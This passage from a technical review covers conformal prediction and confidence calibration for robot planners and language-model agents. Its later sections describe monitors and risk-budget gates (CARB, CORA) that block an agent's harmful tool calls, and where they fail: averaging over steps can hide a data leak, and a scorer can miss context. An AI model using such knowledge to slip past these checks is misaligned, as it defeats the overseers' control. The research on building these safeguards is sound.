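The actual share of correct plans was close to KnowNo's targets but well above Simple Set's. With the same 75% target for sorting, Simple Set needed help on 87% of steps. KnowNo also depended heavily on a person, and its sorting robot asked for help at least once in 92% of trials.

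The kitchen robot completed 76% of its tasks, below the 85% target. The guarantee covers the choice of action, and assumes that the text given to the model describes the scene correctly and that the robot can carry out the chosen action. It therefore doesn't account for failures such as dropping a bottle. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) applies conformal prediction closer to the robot's movements, to a model that takes both images and text and checks the actions a controller proposes.

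### Regions around pedestrians

The same method can produce safety margins for a moving robot. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) uses the distance between a pedestrian's predicted and actual positions as the score. The threshold is the radius of a circle around each predicted position, and the planner keeps the robot outside the circles. Unlike the margins in p-Sulu, these don't require errors to follow a bell curve.

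To keep the circles valid at every step of a journey, the researchers used Boole's inequality and split the error rate equally over the steps. In their first test, a robot moved among three simulated pedestrians for 20 steps of an eighth of a second each, so an error rate of 5% for the whole journey left 0.25% for each step. With 2,000 recorded cases, the radius at each step is the 1,996th smallest error instead of the 1,901st, so it depends on a handful of the worst predictions.

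In 498 of 500 new cases (99.6%), the pedestrians stayed inside their circles at every step. The guarantee required only 95%, so the circles were larger than necessary and the robot had to take wider detours. Replanning at every step improved the average objective value of the robot's path from 414 to 367 (lower is better), because predictions for the near future need smaller circles. Replanning stays within the overall risk limit because the planner divides the 5% over the whole journey in advance and never renews it.

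The second test used a driving simulator, with four pedestrians at an intersection. Each drive lasted 30 seconds and the car replanned twice a second, for a total of 60 steps. With 1,500 recorded cases, splitting the 5% risk over 60 steps would have set each radius to the largest error in the data. Lindemann and colleagues split it over 30 steps, so the guarantee covered only half the drive.

The car came too close to a pedestrian in 1 of 100 drives, and the limit allowed 5. This isn't a strict test of the guarantee, because the researchers used the smallest radius they had computed at any point in the drive for each look-ahead time, and they let the planner violate the distance requirement when it couldn't find a plan otherwise.

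Scoring each path by its worst moment, as KnowNo does with tasks, would avoid the split. But a single radius would have to cover the hardest prediction, usually the one furthest ahead, and would be too large for the next half-second. Engineers can divide each error by the typical error at that look-ahead time, but they need extra data to estimate those typical errors.

### Training a planner to ask less often

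Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, reduce the number of questions by training the language model to produce shorter shortlists. They add a second penalty to the usual logarithmic loss:

loss = logarithmic loss + λ × (probability of the strongest wrong action − cutoff)

The cutoff is the minimum probability an action needs to make the shortlist, and λ sets the weight of the second penalty. That penalty applies only if the shortlist contains both the correct action and the wrong action with the highest probability, so the model learns to include the right action before it learns to exclude the others. In training, the researchers use a smooth approximation of this rule and regularly recompute the cutoff as the model changes.

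Gemma3-1B, a small language model from Google, was trained on missions in a simulated grid world, such as putting a yellow ball next to a red key. At each step the model chose from six actions, including turning, moving forward and picking something up. There were 4,000 missions for training, 400 for calibration and 400 for testing. The table gives the results for a target of 95%.

| Planner | Correct missions | Steps with help | Missions without any help |
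|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Logarithmic loss only | 98.7% | 12.7% | 41.2% |
| CoFineLLM | 98.7% | 9.7% | 49.8% |

The untrained model gave wrong actions high confidence, so all six actions stayed on every shortlist. It still got a perfect score because a person made every decision, and even a useless planner can meet any target that way. Ordinary training produced most of the improvement. Wang and colleagues report that their method cut the help rate by a further 24%, or 3 percentage points.

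CoFineLLM reduced the help rate least with the strictest target, where the robot asks for help most often. With a target of 85%, it cut the rate from 3.7% to 1.0%, but with a target of 96%, it cut the rate only from 14.4% to 13.3%.

The researchers also tested the planner, without recalibrating, on 80 missions in a smaller grid with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars. It completed 98.1% of them correctly. This is only weak evidence that the guarantee holds under a distribution shift, because the new missions were probably easier. Even the model trained with the ordinary loss finished 59% of them without help, compared with 41% of the original missions.

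After this kind of training, engineers should set the final cutoff with cases the training didn't use. The model may do better on cases used in training than on new ones, and then the two groups aren't exchangeable.

### What an average guarantee leaves open

The 90% in the example with 99 cases is an average over all the sets of 99 that engineers might have collected. They collect only one, and it may be unusually easy. The true coverage for a particular set varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, and has a 6% chance of being below 85%. Ren and colleagues allow for this by using 400 cases and a stricter threshold, so that the target holds for 99% of possible calibration sets. They have to calibrate for an error rate of about 11% to promise one of 15%.

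The guarantee is also an average over tasks, so the success rate on hard tasks can be well below the target. If a fifth of a robot's tasks are hard, it meets a 90% target by getting every easy task right and only half of the hard ones.

The tasks that the robot does without help may be the riskiest. The kitchen robot acted without help in 33% of all tasks, and its plans were wrong in 13% of all tasks. If all the wrong plans were in tasks it did without help, 39% of its unassisted plans were wrong. The robot would meet its overall target whether the errors were concentrated in those tasks or spread evenly.

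Each failure counts the same, even though some do more harm than others. If the correct action is missing from a shortlist of two, the robot asks for help and a person can stop it, but if the shortlist contains only the metal bowl, the robot puts it in the microwave without asking.

### When the person gives the wrong answer

The guarantee assumes that the person always picks the correct action when it is on the shortlist. Ren and colleagues list this as a limitation, and their experiments assumed correct answers. People misread questions, and someone who is asked one on most steps may stop reading them carefully.

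Suppose the person answers 5% of questions wrongly, and sorting the three items takes three decisions. At KnowNo's help rate of 58%, the robot would ask about 1.7 questions per task, so roughly 8% of tasks would include a wrong answer. The share of correct plans would fall from 76% to about 70%, below the 75% target. Engineers could account for these errors by calibrating with answers from real users, as long as later users are equally careful.

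A person's correct answer can also break the guarantee if several actions are acceptable. For example, someone who asks for a soda may be happy with either of two brands. For tasks with several steps, the proof requires the person to choose the acceptable action that the model ranked highest, because the calibration assumed that choice. KnowNo therefore shows the options in order of probability and tells the person to pick the first acceptable one.

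### When other people react to the robot

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, calls exchangeability "less plausible" for tasks with many steps. It can fail when the surroundings change, and *When Environments Shift* (2026) gives traffic density, road visibility and social norms as examples. It can also fail because the robot influences what happens around it. Lindemann and colleagues assume the robot's movements don't affect how pedestrians walk, which is roughly true of a cautious car that keeps its distance. But if engineers record pedestrians near a slow car and then use the circles to plan a faster drive, the pedestrians may behave differently.

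In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) simulated a pedestrian who moves away from an approaching car, using a predictor that ignored this reaction. The circles around the predicted positions were meant to contain 90% of walks, but when calibrated on a pedestrian who didn't react, they contained almost none. Recalibrating after every round of drives gave equally bad results in the early rounds, because each new radius changed the car's route and therefore the pedestrian's behaviour. These prediction failures were not necessarily collisions, since a pedestrian who steps away from the car can leave the circle without being in danger.

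The researchers' solution is to start with a very large radius and reduce it gradually, with an extra margin for how much the next change of plan could alter other people's paths. If r is the current radius, q is the radius that the latest data support, and κ limits how strongly others can respond to a change in the radius, then as long as q is below r:

new radius = (q + κ × r) / (1 + κ)

In a second simulation, a drone flew among five others, whose regions had a starting radius of 8 m. The first 200 flights supported a radius of about 1.31 m, and κ was 0.6, so the next radius was 3.82 m. After five rounds, the radius was about 1 m, and the other drones had stayed inside their regions more than 90% of the time throughout. With the pedestrian, this method also met the target, but it needed a radius about 44% larger than the fixed calibration did.

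The guarantee requires engineers to know a safe starting radius and a limit on how strongly others react. That limit is hard to establish for people. The proof also guarantees that the radius settles only if κ is below one third, and the drone test did not meet this condition. The radius still settled, but the test was mild. The other drones had learned to avoid collisions, and even the methods without the extra margin had no collisions.

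Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, recalibrate repeatedly without the extra margin and prove when the process settles. Suppose changing the robot's margin by 1 m changes the margin it needs next time by 0.5 m. An initial error of 1 m then shrinks to about 3 cm after five rounds. If the needed margin changes by 1.2 m instead, the error grows to 2.5 m over the same five rounds, as errors do under unstable dynamics. In simulations with two and three vehicles or robots, their method improved success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods. The guarantee applies fully only after the process settles, since each round's data come from the previous controller.

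### Adjusting the regions during a journey

Adaptive methods continually correct the regions instead of relying on exchangeability. In a simple version, the robot increases the circle's radius by 9 cm whenever a pedestrian leaves the circle and reduces it by 1 cm whenever they stay inside. The radius can stay within a limited range only if these changes cancel out, which means one miss for every nine hits. Over a long enough journey, the miss rate is therefore close to 10%, however the pedestrians behave.

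*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (2022) brings this approach to robot planning. Ren and colleagues, like Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, object that such guarantees hold only on average over time. The circles can fail 1,000 times in 10,000 steps, all of them at one busy crossing. A robot that spends most of its journey in empty corridors, where the circles nearly always hold, will have small circles when it reaches the crowd. The average is therefore a poor guide to the probability of completing the whole journey without a collision.

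The robot also has to find out whether each prediction was right. A robot that predicts a pedestrian's path can then see where the pedestrian went, but a kitchen robot that picks the wrong bowl without asking may never detect its mistake.

### Limiting how far a new controller departs from a safe one

A robot doesn't know how people will react to a new controller, but its software can compute how often the new controller would choose each action. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use this to decide how much of a new controller's behaviour to allow. They start with a controller whose risk is already acceptable and limit how much more often the robot may take each action:

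probability of an action ∝ the smaller of (new probability) and (β × safe probability)

Suppose the safe controller drives around a row of chairs 90% of the time and squeezes between them the other 10%, while a faster new controller squeezes between them 80% of the time. Suppose also that driving around fails on 2% of attempts and squeezing through fails on 30%.

| β | Share of trips through the gap | Risk of failure |
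|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 4.8% |
| 0.8 | 29% | 10% |
| 2 | 50% | 16% |
| 8 | 80% | 24.4% |

With a limit of 10%, the engineers would choose β = 0.8. They don't know the failure rates of the two routes, so they estimate the risk from the safe controller's records. The robot would squeeze through about 2.9 times as often as it did under the safe controller, so they weight each recorded squeeze by about 2.9 and each trip around the chairs by about 0.8. To be cautious, they also count the next, unseen trip as a failure.

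Prinster and colleagues start from the safest value of β and stop before the first one whose estimated risk exceeds the limit. Picking the highest β that seemed safe would tend to select values whose risk had been underestimated, a problem that also affects planners that search through sampled futures. They prove that the average risk under their method is at most the limit plus a term that depends on how much the chosen β would change if one recorded case were replaced. The proof uses exact weights, which take too long to compute, so the experiments use approximations.

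None of their experiments involved a moving robot. In one, a program chose which records to learn from in three datasets, with a 20% limit on choosing forbidden ones. It kept to the limit, and its predictions improved as it learned. In another, a small language model proposed sequences in a simulated version of biological design. Without a limit, more than 80% of its proposals were soon unusable. With limits somewhat above 60%, it found slightly better sequences than with no limit, probably because it wasted fewer attempts. These limits are far looser than a robot near people would need.

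The method corrects for changes in the robot's own choices, but it assumes that the situations the robot faces stay the same. On a drive among pedestrians, each action affects the next situation. Engineers could treat the whole drive as a single action, but the probability ratios between the robot's controller and the safe one multiply from step to step. A controller that is twice as likely as the safe one to take each of ten actions is 1,024 times as likely to take all ten, so capping the ratio for the whole drive would force the controller to behave much like the safe one.

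## Long runs by language-model agents and what their confidence reveals

A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly gets an action from a language model, such as a web search or a command, carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, until the task is finished. A run can take thousands of steps, and a mistake usually stays in the model's input until the run ends. KnowNo, the robot planner in the previous section, scored each task by its least confident step, so it did not need to combine the confidences of separate steps. The obvious way to estimate the chance that a whole run succeeds is to multiply the probabilities of its steps.

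### Why calibrated steps can give the wrong total

Multiplying the confidences of each step can give the wrong probability that a run succeeds, even if every step's confidence is perfectly calibrated. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* gives an example in which an agent takes two steps, and both succeed if a coin lands heads. Each step succeeds half the time, so a stated confidence of 50% is calibrated for both. The product is 25%, but the run succeeds 50% of the time. If the first step instead succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the confidences are still calibrated and the product is still 25%, but the run never succeeds.

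For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes:

P(both succeed) = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two steps each succeed with probability 0.9 and their outcomes are independent, the run succeeds with probability 0.81. A correlation of 0.5 between the outcomes adds 0.5 × 0.09, which raises the probability to 0.855. With more than two steps, the correlations between pairs are not enough to calculate the run's probability of success. The exact probability is the product of each step's probability of success given that all the earlier steps succeeded. If two steps both need the same coin flip to land heads, these probabilities are 0.5 and 1.

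If one error makes others more likely, the errors are positively correlated, and multiplying the confidences for each step underestimates the chance that the whole run succeeds. When the product is too high, the more likely cause is overconfidence at individual steps. For example, suppose an agent states 95% confidence at every step but succeeds at only 90% of them. Over ten independent steps, the product of its stated confidences is 60%, while the true probability of success is 35%.

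The survey measured this effect on chains of four unrelated questions. The average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate (the calibration error) was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for whole chains. In the one condition where errors were measurably correlated, compounded overconfidence contributed 0.468 to the discrepancy, and dependence between the steps contributed 0.048.

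### Household tasks with up to 50 steps

The same paper reports longer runs in ALFWorld, a simulated household. Two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, attempted 134 different games with a limit of 50 steps. At every step, the agent stated its confidence in the action and its forecast for the whole task. A planner built into the simulator calculated how many moves remained, and the researchers counted a step as correct if it didn't make the remaining plan longer.

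Multiplying Qwen's success rates over the first 20 steps predicts that 49% of runs will have no errors, but the actual figure was 62%. Over all 50 steps, the predicted figure is 14% and the actual figure was 27%. The errors were concentrated in some of the runs, as positive correlation implies. Part of this concentration came from differences in difficulty between games. Among repeats of the same game, the correlation was 0.035 for Qwen and indistinguishable from zero for Llama. With a stricter rule that required each step to make progress, the correlation was 0.395 for Qwen and 0.265 for Llama.

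| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that succeeded | 51% | 32% |
| Forecast minus actual success rate, steps 1 to 10 | −12 points | +30 points |
| Forecast minus actual success rate, steps 41 to 50 | +42 points | +83 points |
| Average position of the first error | 35% of the way through | 20% of the way through |
| Stated confidence in the action at the first error | 86% | 84% |
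| Remaining plan later returned to its earlier length | 60% | 63% |
| Success rate of runs with an error | 10% | 8% |

Both agents repaired the damage from their first error in about 60% of runs, but they seldom finished the task afterwards. When the first error came early in the run, the success rate was 3% for Qwen and 6% for Llama. The researchers say the agents used up their remaining steps undoing the damage. That is plausible under a fixed step limit, but harder games probably caused both more errors and more failures, and these figures don't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of lost steps.

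The overconfidence at late steps arises partly because most runs still unfinished at step 45 fail. An agent that keeps its forecast steady therefore becomes overconfident as the limit approaches, even if the forecast was right at the start.

Averaging over all the steps can hide this change. On 300 shorter question-answering tasks, Qwen2.5-32B was underconfident by 17 points at step 1 and overconfident by 32 points at step 6, but its overall calibration error was only 0.125. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, answered more of the same questions correctly but was overconfident at every step.

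### Must long tasks fail exponentially?

When steps are independent and any error is fatal, as for the robot in the first section, the chance of finishing falls exponentially with the number of steps. Some people take this as proof that language models can't handle long tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from the same assumptions but solve for the number of steps H that an agent with a step accuracy of p completes with probability s:

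H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent with a step accuracy of 99% has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps, and at 99.99%, 6,931. Small improvements in accuracy can therefore make much longer tasks possible. To go from 1,000 steps to 2,000 at the same chance of success, an agent has to improve only from 99.93% to about 99.97%, a difference too small for most short tests to detect.

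They tested whether real models behave this way with a task that requires no planning. The model receives a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. Each turn, it gets one of the words and must add that word's number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when the models answered without writing out any reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of the trials.

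A constant error rate of about one turn in 22 would produce that result, but the error rate rose as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and varied the share that were wrong. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so a long input alone reduces accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further when the history contained more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. They suggest that it arises because models are trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with more errors.

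Larger models were no less prone to self-conditioning, but models that wrote out their reasoning before answering were unaffected. These models also completed far more steps in a single turn. In 2025, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without written reasoning, while its reasoning version, R1, completed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432, and GPT-5 reached more than 2,100.

Self-conditioning can't affect the chance of a perfect run, because it starts only after the first error. It matters in tasks where an agent could recover from an error, because it makes further errors more likely when the agent needs to correct the first.

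### Retries, repairs and votes

Agents can often detect a failed step and try again. Suppose a step fails 1% of the time, and a check, such as a software test, catches 90% of the errors before the agent moves on. About 0.1% of steps then leave an error behind, which raises the chance of completing 100 steps from 37% to 90%. The chance still falls exponentially with the number of steps, though more slowly, and is 36% at 1,000 steps.

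The exponential decline disappears if the agent can also repair errors later. Suppose it has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step and, once wrong, a 20% chance per step of recovering. The probability of being in a wrong state then levels off at 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.20), or about 5%. In this respect the agent is like the corridor robot that got regular position fixes.

Agents recover easily from some failures. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) introduced faults in tools and logins with a probability of 20%, and most models completed nearly as many tasks as they did without the faults. But agents don't get an error message when their own reasoning is wrong, as they usually do when a tool fails. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, reports that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by checking it themselves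 without outside evidence.

Voting can correct errors without an outside check. The program asks for the same step several times and accepts the first answer that is k votes ahead of the alternatives. If each vote is independently right with probability p, and all the wrong votes agree with each other, which is the worst case, then:

P(the step is right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

If each vote is right 99% of the time and the program accepts an answer once it leads by four votes, a step goes wrong about once in 96 million. The chance of completing a million steps is then about 99%, compared with practically zero without voting. The program needs only about four votes per step on average. In 2025 Elliot Meyerson and others used voting at each step to solve a million-step puzzle with language models.

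Voting fails when the votes share an error. If the model usually gives the same wrong answer at even one of the million steps, more votes make failure more certain, as with the ensemble of networks all trained on dry floors. The program must also be able to compare the answers, which is easy for puzzle moves but harder for paragraphs of a report. Sinha and colleagues tried combining parallel answers in their running-total task and found that it didn't match the gains from a larger model.

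The simple formula still fits tasks with no checks and tasks where an error can't be undone, such as paying the wrong person. It is also a fair approximation when the agent has little time left, because repairing an error may not leave enough time to finish.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task agents can complete, based on the time people need for it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, cite METR's finding that the 50% horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024. Chen and colleagues note that the trend is contested, because it is unclear whether tasks are comparable between generations of models or whether time on a benchmark reflects messier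 real work.

If an agent had a constant chance of failing per minute of task length, measured by how long the task takes a person, its 80% horizon would be 32% of its 50% horizon. A 50% horizon of ten hours would mean an 80% horizon of a little over three hours. If the limit on failure were 1%, the longest permitted task would take a person less than nine minutes.

The gap is wider if some tasks are too hard for the agent whatever their length. An agent that fails a quarter of the tasks at every length has no 80% horizon, however long its 50% horizon is. Khanal and colleagues cite an earlier result on a set of simulated retail requests, where GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts and completed 25% of the tasks eight times out of eight. If every task had been equally hard and the attempts independent, the second figure would have been 2%, so the agent must have handled some requests reliably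 and others hardly ever.

Khanal and colleagues then tested how reliability changes with task length, using 396 tasks, ten open models and 23,392 runs. They gave partial credit for completed parts of a task. In software engineering, the average score fell from 0.90 for tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 0.44 for tasks of two hours or more. In document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71, possibly because human time is a poor measure of the number of steps an agent needs. A person may take hours to read documents that an agent can load with a few commands. Giving the agents a memory of earlier events didn't improve any of the ten models' scores on long tasks, and it lowered the scores of some models.

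### Does confidence warn in time?

A warning from a confidence score is most useful while the agent can still change course. Researchers usually measure how well such a score separates success from failure with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen successful run has a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Because the AUROC measures only ranking, an agent that states 99% confidence for every success and 98% for every failure has an AUROC of 1 even though it is badly calibrated.

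In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tracked confidence through runs of up to 80 searches and page visits. Five open models answered difficult research questions from three benchmarks, with eight attempts at each question. In runs of at least 11 steps, no confidence signal averaged above 0.60 halfway through, and all were still below 0.70 at 90% of the way through. At the end, the model's stated confidence averaged 0.85.

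| Task and signal | AUROC halfway | AUROC at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Research questions, stated confidence, average | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| BrowseComp web questions, GLM-4.7's stated confidence | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| BrowseComp web questions, outside monitor watching GLM-4.7 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Command-line coding tasks, GLM-4.7's stated confidence | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Command-line coding tasks, Qwen3.5-27B's stated confidence | 0.66 | 0.85 |
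| Command-line coding tasks, Qwen3.5-122B's stated confidence | 0.78 | 0.87 |

The researchers attribute the weak early signal to changes of direction. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, agents changed search direction at least once in 87% of runs, and 8.5 times per run on average. Low confidence in a search is a poor predictor of the final answer if the agent is about to abandon that search. After the last change, confidence was a much better predictor. For GLM-4.7 on questions of medium difficulty, the AUROC rose from 0.54 just before the last change to 0.82 five steps after it. Easy and hard questions showed the same pattern, so difficulty alone doesn't explain it.

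The prompt could also have caused the weak early signal. In the main experiment, Li and colleagues asked models how likely the current step was to find relevant information, not how likely the run was to succeed. They therefore tried two other prompts, both about the final answer, with one model on two of the benchmarks, and the early signal was still weak.

Confidence was more useful early on in coding tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because commands change files, so an early mistake is harder to recover from than a bad search. Agents also changed direction less often in coding tasks, about twice per run. A second language model, which monitored the agent for patterns such as repeated failed searches, did better than the agent's own confidence at every point they checked up to 90% of the way through.

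Simple patterns in an agent's behaviour can also mislead. Khanal and colleagues record a "meltdown" when the mix of tools an agent used in its last few steps suddenly becomes more disorderly. The strongest models had the highest meltdown rates, up to 19%, which the researchers attribute to more ambitious strategies. The measure would also miss an agent that keeps repeating the same call, because repetition makes the mix more orderly.

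A live monitor also can't identify the halfway point of a run while the run is in progress. It can count steps, though, and in the ALFWorld tests a forecast based only on the step number had an AUROC of 0.76 for Qwen and 0.77 for Llama, compared with 0.53 and 0.29 for the models' own forecasts. Llama's own forecasts did worse than chance, meaning they were generally higher for runs that failed.

Recalibration, which adjusts forecasts to match past success rates, didn't solve this. It reduced Llama's calibration error to almost zero by turning nearly every forecast into the same number. The forecasts were then right on average but couldn't be used to predict which runs would fail.

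### Stopping early or starting again

For research questions, these results favour letting the agent finish before deciding whether to start again. Halfway through, a rule that flagged every run with a stated confidence below 90% caught 96% of the failures, but only 64% of the flagged runs failed, barely above the 62% failure rate for all runs. At the end, the same rule caught 76% of the failures, and 88% of the flagged runs had failed.

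Li and colleagues compared two ways of responding to an agent's low confidence. The first made the agent pause and rethink whenever its confidence dropped. The second restarted the task if the agent's final confidence was low and told it that its previous answer was probably wrong. For a similar number of steps, restarting gave higher accuracy with both models on all three benchmarks.

Even the final confidence isn't good enough for a strict limit on risk. By a rough calculation from the average rates, the 90% rule would accept a little under half of the first answers, and about a third of those would be wrong, compared with 62% of all first answers. Restarting is safe only if the first run did no lasting damage, which is usually true of web searches but not of sending emails or deleting files.

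### Carrying uncertainty from step to step

The Kalman filter uses equations of motion to compute how an error in speed becomes an error in position. There is no such equation for how a misread web page changes an agent's tenth action, so researchers have proposed approximate rules. SAUP weights each step's uncertainty according to the agent's situation at that step, then takes the root mean square of the weighted values. UProp separates the uncertainty in the current decision from the part inherited from earlier decisions.

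With equal weights, nine steps with an uncertainty of 0.1 and one of 0.9 have a mean of 0.18 and a root mean square of 0.30, so SAUP's use of the root mean square gives a single doubtful step more influence than averaging would. The result, like ensemble disagreement, is a score, not a probability of failure. Li and colleagues point out that both methods assume the middle steps carry useful information about the outcome, and that neither paper tested how far into a run this starts to be true.

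*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) tested whether methods developed for single answers work on whole runs. Five models handled customer-service requests and other tasks that require tools, drawn from four datasets. The table gives the average AUROC across combinations of model and dataset, using the best version of each method for each combination. This inflates all the figures somewhat, especially for methods with many versions.

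| Method | Extra work for each task | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities the model gave to the words of its actions | None | 0.628 |
| Model judges its own run | One more request to the model | 0.691 |
| Compare the final messages of repeated runs | Three more runs | 0.603 |
| Compare the actions in repeated runs | Three more runs | 0.705 |
| Second model compares the outcomes of repeated runs | Three more runs and three requests | 0.686 |

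The word probabilities were the least dependable, because their results varied greatly with how the researchers combined the steps. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom requests, averaging one such score over all steps gave an AUROC of 0.73, while using only the first step gave 0.23. No method worked well for every model and dataset. The self-judgements take little compute and did reasonably well in most cases, but some were worse than chance on airline requests.

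Bouchard and Chauhan also tried several rules modelled on SAUP. On the customer-service datasets, the best rule averaged 0.43, compared with 0.53 for using only the last step. This isn't a fair test of SAUP, because the original method needs a separate record of the agent's thoughts, and one version needs training labels that these datasets lack. The study computed all its scores from completed runs, so the results don't show whether any of the methods could stop a run in time.

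### Consistency across repeated runs

The reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest include GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers ran every task five times and turned off deliberate randomness in the answers where the model allowed it.

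They measure consistency with a score for each task, where p is the share of its runs that succeed:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent succeeds every time or fails every time. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. One unusual result lowers the score sharply, and a high score doesn't mean the agent performs well.

Consistency was low for all the models, including the newest. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways of solving a task. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning made some models noticeably less successful. Overall, reliability improved much less over the two years than accuracy did.

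Some inconsistency can be useful to a user who can restart a task. If an agent succeeds half the time and its attempts are independent, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds. Restarting doesn't help if the agent fails the same way every time. To benefit from restarts, the user also needs a way to recognise a successful attempt.

The agents' own confidence is only partly reliable. After each run, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was. Recent models were clearly better calibrated than older ones, and the Claude models did particularly well. But the models' ability to give successful runs higher confidence than failed ones improved only on the airline tasks. It didn't noticeably improve on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than earlier ones. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's summary page, *Key Findings*, suggests that developers aren't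 yet training models for consistency or for this kind of ranking.

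## Risk budgets that stop a language-model agent

An agent's confidence gives only weak early warning that a run will fail, but engineers can use even a weak risk score to limit harm if they first test it on past runs. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, Conformal Agent Risk Budget (CARB), which puts a gate between the agent and its tools. When the agent proposes a tool call, such as sending an email, a scorer rates the risk from 0 to 1. If the score is above a threshold, the gate blocks the call, ends the run and hands the task to a person or an isolated test system. Engineers set the threshold so that the average harm per run stays within a budget.

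### Setting the threshold from recorded runs

The engineers first record runs without a gate and list the events that count as harm, such as private data leaving the organisation. A run's loss is 1 if any listed event happens before the gate stops it, and 0 otherwise. Repairing the damage later doesn't remove the loss. For each candidate threshold, a program replays the recorded runs, cuts each one off where the gate would have stopped it, and adds up the losses. With n recorded runs and a budget of α, CARB picks the highest threshold for which:

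(1 + total loss) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 492 recorded runs and a budget of 5%, the numerator can be at most 24.65, which is 5% of 493. The numerator counts the recorded runs in which the threshold lets harm through, plus 1 because the next run might be harmful too. The threshold may therefore let harm through in at most 23 of the recorded runs.

This rule is called conformal risk control, and Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) give a short proof in *Conformal Risk Control*. If the engineers could also see the next run, they could choose the highest threshold at which at most 24 of all 493 runs were harmful. If the runs are exchangeable, the next run is equally likely to be any of the 493, so its chance of harm at that threshold is at most 24/493, or 4.9%. The threshold they actually chose can't be higher than this one, because it already allows for a harmful next run. A lower threshold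 only stops runs earlier, so the chance of harm at the chosen threshold is also at most 4.9%.

Conformal prediction, which the KnowNo robot used, is the special case where the loss is 1 if the correct action is missing from the shortlist and 0 otherwise. With 99 cases and a 10% error rate, the formula allows nine misses, which gives the same threshold as before. The general version also works for partial losses. Angelopoulos and colleagues used it to mark growths in images of the gut. They set a 10% limit on the average share of each growth that the software missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average was 9.87%.

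The proof fails if a stricter threshold can cause more harm. Suppose an agent withdraws money from one account and then deposits it in another. Stopping it between the two steps leaves the money missing. If that counts as a harm, a strict threshold could do worse than a loose one. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the formula can then allow almost any level of harm. One repair is to assign each threshold the worst loss at any stricter setting. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead bases the guarantee on stability, which roughly means that removing one recorded case has little effect on the result. Prinster and colleagues needed a similar argument, because changing how often a robot takes each action can raise or lower its expected loss.

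### Harm per step and harm per run

Some methods set the budget per action instead of per run. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal risk control to decide which taps, swipes and text entries a phone agent may carry out by itself. When *CORA* blocks an action, a second model recommends asking the user to confirm, making the agent reconsider, or giving up.

The paper describes a setting of 1% as meaning that at most 1% of the agent's autonomous actions are harmful on average. But the formula bounds the harmful share of all proposed actions, including those the gate blocks. If the gate blocks half of them, up to 2% of the actions the agent carries out could be harmful. Even with a true risk of 1% per action carried out, the chance of at least one harmful action grows over a long run.

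A per-step limit can also miss harm because it averages over steps. Suppose an agent leaks private data in 20% of its runs, always at the 50th and last step. The harm rate per step is 2% in those runs and 0.4% on average. That average is below a limit of 1% per step, so every run would go ahead and one in five would still leak. Yu and colleagues prove that this can happen with any limit, because adding enough harmless steps brings the average below it.

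*ToolChain-CRC* (2026) also applies conformal risk control to whole runs, but it combines the estimated risks of individual steps, so several moderate risks can produce a large one.

### What the scorer sees

A tool call may look harmless without its history. Yu and colleagues give the example of an agent that opens a confidential certificate and puts one of its details in a note. If the agent later emails that note to an outsider, the scorer can detect the leak only by connecting the email to the certificate.

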